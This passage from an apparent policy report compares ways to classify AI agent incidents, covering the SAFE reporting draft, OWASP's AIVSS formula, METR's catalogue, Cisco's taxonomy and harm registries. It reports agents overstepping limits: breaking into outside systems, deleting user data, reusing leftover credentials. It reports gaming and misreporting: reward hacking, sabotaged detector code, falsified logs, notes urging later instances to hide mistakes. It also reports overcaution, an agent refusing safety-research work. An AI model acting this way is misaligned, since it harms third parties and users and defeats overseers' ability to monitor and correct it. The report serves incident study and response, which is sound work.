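The most developed plan for extending security practice to agents is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by the Open Secure AI Alliance. This coalition started on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 when it released the draft on 4 August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. One of these organizations had been a victim less than a month earlier.

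Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a proposal under which members would have to report any event in which an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also have to report certain near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The duty to report would not depend on what the agent intended.

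These criteria cover the attacks on outside companies but leave out many other scope violations. The Codex deletions would probably not qualify, because the agent destroyed the user's own files and revealed nothing confidential. The port sweep that OpenAI's staff traced on 27 June took place inside the company's own network, so it would have counted as a near miss at most. SAFE therefore applies to scope violations that resemble breaches, and a company could comply with it without reporting that an agent had wiped its customers' disks.

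Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, and security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the 30-day report. The four-day deadline matches the one the US Securities and Exchange Commission set in 2023 for listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident.

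Whether a company meets the four-day limit depends largely on when the period starts. Anthropic identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July, notified the organisations on Monday and published its account on Thursday, so it would have met the limit. OpenAI would have met it too if the period ran from 20 July, when its staff linked their agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. If it ran from the alert on Saturday 27 June, the first report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A report then might have prompted someone to ask why the run was still going. But it would have been due only if the draft's definition of a near miss includes events inside a company's own network, so that definition matters more than the number of days.

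The draft also requires members to preserve evidence, including prompts, traces of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the program followed NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. He compared the harness around an agent to a flight recorder.

This conflates two different parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders help investigators reconstruct a crash. NASA's system collects confidential reports that pilots and others volunteer, mainly about events that did not end in a crash, and people file them partly because they get protections in return. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a short commentary on the draft, describes those protections. The reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots. NASA removes the reporter's identity,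 and the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

SAFE has the recorder but so far lacks most of that bargain. Reports would go to the alliance itself, and nobody has yet put its design principle of removing names into practice. There is no safe harbour (legal protection for a company that discloses damaging facts about itself), so a company that reports an intrusion by its own agent may be creating evidence for the victim's lawyers. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. This is weak evidence, because the people most willing to share are also the most likely to join.

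*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws seven design choices from the literature that can be used to judge what SAFE is missing: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, which incidents count, how far the risk must have materialised, enforcement, anonymity, and what happens after a report. SAFE's drafters have given fairly definite answers on most of these, but their answers on enforcement and anonymity are thin. Both affect whether a company will report an embarrassing incident.

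SAFE was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed the draft as open for comment. The draft is in the alliance's public GitHub repository. The alliance had by then moved to the Linux Foundation, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. The three are reportedly planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would issue guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents and start work in late 2026 or early 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays a report by The Information, describes the planned body as industry-led and without government oversight.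 If both schemes go ahead, Hugging Face and OpenAI could report the same intrusion to different bodies under different rules.

### OWASP's risk categories and the AIVSS score

Security teams also rate weaknesses before anything goes wrong, so that they know which to fix first. Many use lists published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation. OWASP released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). It also runs the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

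The scoring system has its own list of ten core risks, which overlaps with the Top 10:

- misuse of tools
- violation of access controls
- failures that cascade from one agent to others
- exploitation of the way agents coordinate
- impersonation of identities
- manipulation of an agent's memory or context
- insecure interaction with critical systems
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- actions that nobody can trace
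- manipulation of goals or instructions

Most of OWASP's example scenarios involve an attacker, but a few do not need one. Under tool misuse, OWASP describes an agent with high privileges that misreads "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory, which is close to what happened with Codex. The list has no separate entry for an agent that exceeds its authorisation on its own initiative, so an assessor has to file such a case under tools or access control.

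AIVSS produces a number from 0 to 10 in four steps.

The assessor starts with a base score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard rating for software flaws. The score reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw, what privileges the attack requires, and how badly it could affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, which rates damage to other connected systems separately. This suits agents because they often have access to several systems.

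The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. Each factor scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if unrestricted, and the scores add up to at most 10.

The third step is to calculate the "agentic uplift", the amount by which these capabilities increase the score:

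Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.

Finally, the assessor adds the uplift to the base score and multiplies the total by a mitigation factor:

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

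The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and those above zero but below 4.0 low.

OWASP gives the example of an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them for privileged actions. The CVSS base score is 8.7. The agent gets a full point on each of seven factors, half a point each for unpredictability and working with other agents, and none for self-modification, for a total of 8 out of 10. The increase over the base score is (10 − 8.7) × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.01. With no mitigation, the final score is 9.7, so the agent's capabilities raise the weakness from high to critical.

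With strong protections, the same case scores 9.71 × 0.67, or 6.5, which is medium and below the original CVSS score. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but its formula applies the mitigation factor to that floor too. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional, and here it lowers the result by two severity bands.

AIVSS rates weaknesses rather than incidents. Its formula has no term for how many files the agent deleted or whether anyone recovered them. A team could calculate the score of 9.7 before the agent had done anything. Two companies with the same agent and the same flaw would get the same score even if one had lost its database and the other had caught the problem in testing.

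It also has trouble with violations in which the software worked as designed. CVSS rates flaws, and a user who gives Codex full access has not exposed one in the usual sense. If an assessor enters zero for the flaw and keeps the other values from the example, the uplift alone is 10 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 7.8, so a capable agent gets a high score even without a flaw. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP sensibly advises reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on a patch. That advice would have helped the Codex users, who had no flaw to patch but could have removed much of the agent's access.

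### Priority levels and Meta's "Sev 1"

To rank an actual event, responders commonly use a scale of four priority levels, P0 to P3. Microsoft has adapted it for agents:

| Level | What responders have found | Respond within | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is still doing so | 1 hour | Unauthorised payments, exposure of personal data |
| P1, high | The agent has bypassed a policy and could do harm | 4 hours | Failed kill switch, successful prompt injection |
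| P2, medium | Unusual behaviour without confirmed harm | 24 hours | Unexpected tool calls, gaps in the logs |
| P3, low | A fault in the configuration that affects no users | 1 week | Wrongly configured rule |

Responders choose a level and a category within 15 minutes. Microsoft provides nine categories, most of them linked to OWASP's codes. A scope violation falls under "capability breach", which means the agent performed an unauthorised action. Keeping the category separate from the level lets a team record that an agent acted without authorisation before it knows how much damage there is.

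Only P0 requires harm. If an agent has bypassed a control, the incident is already P1, and responders disable the capability or rule involved, put the agent in read-only mode if they can, and review the previous 24 hours of logs. On 27 June, that review would probably have shown OpenAI's staff that agents had taken control of Artifactory the evening before. Requiring people to read the logs even when they think they have an explanation would have added little work compared with what followed.

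In March 2026, Meta rated an incident involving an AI agent "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale, and carried out a security review, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information. An engineer had posted a technical question on a company forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. When an employee acted on the advice, large amounts of company and user data were visible for more than two hours to engineers who had no right to see it. Meta confirmed that an incident had taken place.

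The rating almost certainly reflects the exposed data, since an uninvited forum post alone would be unlikely to receive it. The agent's own scope violation was small, and a person with valid access did the damage by trusting what it had written. Some news coverage called the event an AI "rebellion", but in *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, treats it as an operational failure. Security procedures let Meta respond quickly and proportionately without first settling which description was right. They also make it easy to close the case once the data is private again, before anyone has explained why the agent replied in public.

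### Violations that look like normal work

Security tools are good at spotting known malware and familiar signs of intrusion. An agent that uses a valid credential to do something its account allows may involve neither. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, says that when a model uses access it should not have reached, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Agents are also unpredictable, so the same failure may look different next time. If security teams can't detect or fix these events with their normal tools, it is fair to ask why they should be responsible for them.

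Some evidence supports this objection. The alerts that reached responders in June and July came from noisy behaviour, such as a port sweep or data leaving through Tor. Anthropic's models got into three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

But security teams already face this difficulty with thieves who use stolen passwords and with dishonest employees, who also look like legitimate users. Security teams treat both as their responsibility and look for patterns of behaviour as well as known signatures. Krell was arguing for SAFE, not against a security label. He expects near misses to provide the greatest value, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news, and other organisations running similar systems could learn from the pattern.

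Tools for examining agents' behaviour already exist. Uber has given the alliance a system called ADR (agentic AI detection and response), which reconstructs the chain of causes behind an agent's actions. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. This is evidence that an organisation can collect such records at scale, though Uber's detection rate would be more useful to know. With the full chain, a responder could see that a deletion came from a clean-up step the user never requested. The tool would still need the user's request in the log and a way to decide what that request covered, which is harder than matching a signature.

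This kind of monitoring works only for the organisation that runs the agent. An outside victim sees a login with a working password and may have no reason to question it. The duty to notify therefore matters more here than in an ordinary breach, where victims often find the intruder themselves. Security teams already know how to fulfil that duty.

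## The case for classifying them by the agent's conduct

A security team can usually close a case once it has shut out the intruder and repaired the flaw. OpenAI's responders did both in early July, but their repair of Artifactory lasted only a few hours. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Each repair closed one route, but the models still tended to look for another when they could not finish a task.

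Responders who classify by conduct ask what the agent did to get past its limits and whether it would do so again, and they keep the case open until those questions are answered. OpenAI eventually took a similar approach. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. Stopping them would make little sense if the only problem had been a flaw in a package store.

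### What a harmless violation can reveal

An act that does no damage can still show what a model is inclined to do. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes three attempts that the research laboratory Transluce found in the records of urlquery.net, a website-scanning service. Between 25 May and 21 June, agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses after normal retrieval failed. In one case, the web-security company Cloudflare blocked a download from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Within minutes the agent tried to exploit the site, then fetched the same public file from the institute's pre-production server. None of the exploits worked. Transluce linked two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents based on the attempts' targets, tactics and timing.

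These attempts rank very low when measured by breach or harm. But the agents' conduct resembles the start of the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later, when agents that could not complete a task by approved means looked for a way into someone else's system.

Developers run thousands of copies of one model, so whatever leads one copy to break a limit will probably lead others to do the same in similar conditions. The damage depends largely on which credentials and networks the agent can reach, and companies keep giving agents more of both. A harmless violation is therefore a chance to correct the model before a similar act causes damage.

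This reasoning assumes that conduct in small matters carries over to large ones. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as exploiting bugs in the scoring code or the task setup instead of solving the problem. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also made the models cheat more often when cheating required evading oversight, with the rate rising from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to spread between them.

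In 2025, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat at programming also began to deceive people, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When researchers asked the model to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. The effect was much smaller when the training prompts told the model that cheating was allowed. The same act had different consequences depending on whether it broke a rule, which is a good reason to record whether an act was authorised as well as the act itself.

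Anthropic also reran the situations behind its own 2026 incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of these runs and newer models in about 30%. If the situations were the same, the difference must come from the models. A reviewer who blamed the incidents entirely on a misconfigured network would have had no reason to run that comparison.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

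METR catalogues incidents by conduct alone. Its 44 cases include only acts that were clearly against the user's intention, and none comes from a test designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. METR started the collection for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

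Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests of models that companies shared with it. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents. METR had an AI agent search for these cases and included every individual incident described in enough detail. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (13 about Mythos Preview, seven about Opus 4.7 and one about Opus 4.6) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use. Companies taking part in the assessment contributed the last two anonymously.

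METR scores each case on two axes, overreach and deception. Overreach means that the agent knowingly exceeded its scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception means that it took steps to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Each axis has four tiers, based on the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the act. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

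A Claude Opus 4.7 model then ranks each case within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Neither score includes damage, so a harmless escape from a sandbox can rank above a deleted database if the deletion took one ordinary command.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. METR also marks the cases that were nearly severe enough for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their owners' control. It judges that agents were far from able to sustain such a deployment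 against a determined effort to shut it down.

Those results describe the agents of early 2026, and the reassuring one about monitoring may already be out of date. The Decoder still gave the total as 44 in its report on the Hugging Face attack. In that attack, some agents tested ways of falsifying their own action logs. On 6 October METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Later that month METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

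### Selected cases and a model as grader

Nearly half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, which partly reflects how much that company publishes. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or kept them to themselves.

Lemieux and Abouzeid have the same problem with their 18 incidents. They chose the incidents from disclosures, have no cases in which agents met the same obstacle and behaved well, and know the total number of runs only for AISI's tests. The companies' own searches are also incomplete. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases, and Anthropic found a fourth cybersecurity incident that its first scan of old test records had missed.

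Because of these gaps, the collections cannot be used to estimate rates or rank developers, but the gaps matter less for classification. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can do something, and a severity scale needs clear examples at each level more than it needs a random sample. Records of breaches and harms also depend on what people notice and choose to report.

The choice of grader is harder to defend. Opus 4.7 scored seven incidents that involved Opus 4.7 and at least 14 that involved other Claude models. It might score conduct like its own leniently or be persuaded by the reasoning in those transcripts, as the models that read the Hugging Face transcripts often were.

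*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked model judges against human reviewers on programming tasks and found them highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. Many of METR's cases are ambiguous because the public accounts contain very little information. METR limits the effect of grading errors by using the model to place cases within a tier, and it publishes its rubric, prompts and individual scores in an appendix so that anyone can rerun the grading with another developer's model. Until someone does, the tiers deserve more trust than small differences in score.

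### Current rates of cheating

Controlled tests avoid the selection problem because the tester counts every run. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
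| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has developed benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models were among the worst performers.

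Gray Swan makes the disposition argument that a model which cheats when little is at stake "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher" (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). It wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 200 chances in a week would cheat once or twice.

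In a July 2026 study covered by CyberScoop, AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its propensity to cheat. The researchers suspect that the differences between models come from developers' training and alignment techniques. If so, developers can change the behaviour, which gives them a reason to record it separately from any security flaw it exposes.

Cheating and scope violations overlap but are not the same. AISI counted attacks on unrelated systems as cheating, along with searching the internet for solutions, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were both cheating and exceeding their scope. But an agent can cheat within the files it was told to edit, by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. It can also exceed its scope without trying to improve a score, as Operator did when it bought the eggs. A rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios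 is therefore weak evidence of how likely GPT-6.2 Astra is to delete the wrong folder.

The tracker also includes prompt injection tests, on which different models lead. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Google also made the model with the 62.8% cheating rate. That is a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive, but resisting an outsider's instructions and staying within limits unprompted may well be separate skills.

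### Cisco's test of whether the agent drifted or was pushed

*Evolving With Agentic Risk*, from the networking company Cisco, builds this distinction into a taxonomy. The second version has a category called Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go off course without an identifiable instruction from outside. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document supplied the new direction, Cisco classifies the case as Goal Hijacking. The two need different defences because filtering what an agent reads can stop an injection, but it won't stop an agent from skipping an approval on its own initiative.

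Cisco divides autonomy failures into three techniques:

- **Excessive Agency:** the agent exceeds its authority, for instance by ignoring a required approval or using a resource outside the task.
- **Goal Drift:** it adds unauthorised work, replaces its goal or gradually drops its own constraints.
- **Reward Hacking:** it pursues the appearance of success, by gaming a metric or getting round a check on its work.

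Cisco classes the Replit deletion as Excessive Agency and notes that the agent also wrongly reported that the deletion could not be rolled back. It puts the Hugging Face attack under both Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency. The Codex deletions seem to fit Excessive Agency too, since an agent can use a resource outside its task without knowing it. METR's definition of overreach excludes them because the agent did not know, so the two schemes would produce different counts from the same logs.

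When agents talk to each other, it is harder to tell whether one drifted or was pushed. One hesitating OpenAI agent went ahead after a peer posted "GO authorization arrived!" on the message board. No outsider had directed the group, so calling the group's conduct an autonomy failure seems right. But that agent took its new direction from a message it had read through a tool, which looks like Goal Hijacking under Cisco's rule. Both labels are useful, because the first points to the training that made the agents so persistent and the second to their trust in messages from unverified sources, which OpenAI has since said it will train against.

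Cisco has also written detailed specifications, which it calls constitutions, so that a model can apply each category consistently to borderline cases. They cover the agent's whole run and distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself from one that it continues. A user stepping in does not count as self-correction. If somebody restores everything the agent destroyed, Cisco may remove the label for the outcome, but it keeps the record of the authorisation violation. Codex's violation would therefore stay on record even though Joey Kudish recovered his files from backups.

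### The typology in *Deviant Machines*

Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, borrow from criminology and call an agent's act deviant if it departs from a rule held by a particular audience, such as the user, the developer or the owner of an outside system. For each incident they record separately whether the act was authorised, who could see it, whether a person could have overruled it at the time, whether it stayed in scope, whether the agent concealed it and who stood to be harmed. They each coded the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements and arrived at eight types.

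| Type | Example | Visibility | Who stood to be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental boundary crossing | Probes of public data providers | Mostly open | Third parties or nobody |
| Collective boundary crossing | Hugging Face attack | Open to other agents, hidden from people | Third party |
| Fabrication toward the principal | Invented earnings figures | Covert | Principal |
| Self-propagating norm authorship | Notes telling a later context to hide mistakes | Covert by instruction | Principal |
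| Quiet under-pursuit | Refusal that spread through a shared notebook | Covert in effect | Principal |
| Principal-conflict intervention | Planted data that undermined an experiment | Open or covert | Principal or third party |
| Coercion of human third parties | Fake identities in AISI's tests | Public or deceptive | Individuals |
| Emergent coordination | Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement | Open | Consumers |

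Several of these violations would never reach a security team. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of the model had to summarise long runs to continue them. Some instances wrote summaries that included instructions to conceal mistakes, and the model often followed those instructions afterwards. OpenAI's monitor caught this after six weeks. No one had broken into anything, and the model was allowed to write every file involved.

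However, the typology covers more than scope violations. In one Anthropic experiment, a Claude agent declined to invent new misalignment techniques, and later agents that shared its notebook also declined. People took three days to notice because the numbers looked normal. An agent that refuses work has failed its principal, but it has not necessarily acted outside its authorisation.

Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that how people treat an agent's act should depend on the means it used, because nobody knows the outcome while they can still prevent it. In the cases they record, the organisations involved condemned the failed probes of data providers, which hurt nobody. Anthropic corrected the notebook refusal without condemning it, although it had set back a safety project. These judgements are few and mostly made by developers about their own models, and the people whose systems the agents touched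 might have judged differently.

### Whether conduct labels read motives into software

Words such as "deception" and "knowingly" come from judging people. METR wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind serious incidents, though it puts the word in quotation marks. A critic can fairly say that an agent has no motives, and that a responder who writes "the agent lied" has recorded a theory as fact.

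Lemieux and Abouzeid deal with this by separately rating their confidence that an agent performed the act and their confidence in the stated reason. For the Hugging Face attack, they rate the first high and the second medium, because accounts of what the agents were after conflict. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents within weeks but never had to revise its account of which models had acted, so a label based only on the act would not have needed to change.

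They also treat an agent's written reasoning as a possibly inaccurate account of its behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale, which suggested that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Caution about the reasoning is sensible, because a responder who took the rationale at face value would clear most of those agents.

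Much of the vocabulary can be tied to observable behavior. For example, an agent that edits its earlier posts after being challenged has left a false record, regardless of what happened inside the model. "Knowingly" is harder to define this way, and METR's overreach score depends on it.

METR's proposal makes even "motive" testable. Investigators would run the model in similar situations to see whether it repeats the behaviour, and check whether particular training runs had rewarded it. They could also remove parts of the training data and see what changes. All of this requires access that outsiders rarely get, including access to the models, complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

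### OpenAI's escalation protocol

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so responders need a rule they can apply the same night. In its August report, OpenAI said it was adding a misalignment escalation protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It gave three examples of behaviour that may call for escalation: attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs, and getting past a third party's security controls. All three can happen without causing damage, and responders can recognise them without knowing why the agent acted.

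OpenAI is also extending the monitors that read agents' chains of thought and tool actions. It had used them mainly on internal coding agents and now wants to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for deception, cheating, sabotage and destructive behaviour, among other things, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to terminate evaluations when nobody answers the page.

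This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when staff saw the message board and let the run continue. Unauthorised coordination between agents is now on the list of examples. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, so a 30-minute limit would have made a large difference. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

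The 30-minute limit has two weak points. OpenAI describes it as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, but a conventional security tool raised the alerts on both of those days. A team could also still dismiss an alert as a false positive because it came from a hacking test, as OpenAI's staff probably did in June. OpenAI would do better to require a pause unless the team can show that somebody authorised the activity.

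For models still in training, OpenAI plans thresholds that separate cases needing immediate containment from those it can correct during the training run or before the next one. Security patches don't sort cases by urgency in this way, and this sorting is probably the most valuable thing a conduct label adds.

When OpenAI published the report, it was still developing the framework that would define the severity levels, and it did not say how many there would be or which behaviour would belong to each. The protocol will also specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour to the public after researchers exposed the wiki episode in September. OpenAI published one on 16 September.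 But public disclosure comes well after triage, and an on-call engineer needs the severity levels to decide whether a note that one agent has left for another is worth waking somebody up.

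## The case for classifying them by the harm they cause

Responders can classify an incident by harm without reading the agent's reasoning. They record who lost what, and how much, so they can rank the event before anyone agrees on why it happened. When Bruno Lemos lost a live database to Codex in July, his loss was the same whether the agent had made a mistake or ignored a limit. Similarly, when Anthropic changed its explanation of its own three incidents, the harm to the affected companies stayed the same.

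Classifying incidents by harm also lets regulators compare agents with other technologies. A firm that loses its customer records faces much the same repair whether the cause was an agent, a thief or a failed disk. A regulator who scores all three on one scale can see which problem is largest. Categories such as overreach and deception don't allow this comparison, because they don't apply to a failed disk. The AI reporting rules of the European Union, California and New York are also based mainly on deaths, injuries and damage, which courts already know how to judge.

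### The CSET taxonomy and MIT's five-point scale

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, offers an optional harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase introduced the taxonomy in 2023. According to Kumar and colleagues, it distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could have happened, and includes a judgement of how autonomous the system was. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to plant malicious code and a maintainer refused it, which could be recorded as potential harm. A harm taxonomy can therefore include near misses, which most AI reporting laws leave out.

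The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a scale adapted from CSET's work to the same database. It distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights. Severity runs from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe) and 5 (catastrophic). MIT has added quantifiable criteria to make the scoring more objective.

Each type of harm has its own score. An agent that wiped a production database might get a high score for property damage and the lowest score for physical harm. Users can filter by one type or by the highest score in any type, so the low score doesn't hide the high one.

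A language model assigns the scores from public reports. For scope violations, the tracker's main weakness is its coverage. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, only 2% of its incidents happened before a system's deployment, and the most common type of system in it is a deepfake video generator. The four cases disclosed in the summer of 2026 all came from tests, and some involved unreleased models. The tracker is better for comparing agent incidents with scams and deepfakes than for studying incidents inside a developer's network.

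### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry focuses more closely on agents and applies a strict test of harm. Kumar and colleagues count harm as "realised" only if a real party suffered a real consequence. They classify a successful attack on a live product as "demonstrated" if it affected nobody.

To enter the registry, an event needs at least one retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes it. It must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, which excludes deepfakes and audits of biased output. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. They set aside another 52 leads that had no retrievable source.

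| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The overall share of harmful records, 38%, therefore mostly reflects how many findings from researchers the registry includes, and does not measure the chance that an agent will do damage.

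The registry has four levels of autonomy, based on how independently the agent acted in the event:

- **Assistant:** it responds to a user's request and has no continuing task of its own.
- **Approval-gated copilot:** a person must confirm a consequential step.
- **Semi-autonomous:** it takes consequential steps without approval for each one, within a task that a user delegated, as Replit's agent did.
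- **Fully autonomous:** it runs continuously with no human check, like a bot that chose and published posts by itself in 2022.

Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, the share with realised harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These figures do not show that autonomy causes harm, because the fully autonomous group contains far more field events and far fewer researchers' findings. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend.

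Each record also names the part of the system involved, from a list of twelve "attack surfaces". Six are types of agent or chatbot: enterprise assistants, coding agents, browser agents, agents that operate a whole computer, consumer chatbots and autonomous operations. Five are components or arrangements: servers that connect models to tools, agent frameworks, plug-ins, multi-agent systems and memory stores. The last is "other".

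The count of 92 safety failures overstates how often the registry shows an AI agent doing damage without an attacker. The registry also includes physical autonomous machines, and its breakdown implies that 44 of the 92 failures involve machines that don't use generative AI. In another ten, the system did not take the harmful action itself. In the remaining 38, a generative system acted with no adversary, and 34 of those cases caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues also use a separate label, "no-adversary autonomous action", for what triggered an event, but they give no total for it.

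Harm is also harder to measure than to notice. Kumar and colleagues left financial loss and reversibility out of their analysis because too few public sources covered them. A responder can usually tell from a public report that somebody lost something, but needs figures from the victim to rank the loss. The people who compiled the registry work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in how serious the problem looks, though anyone can check a record against its source.

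### What the European Union requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
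- serious harm to property or the environment

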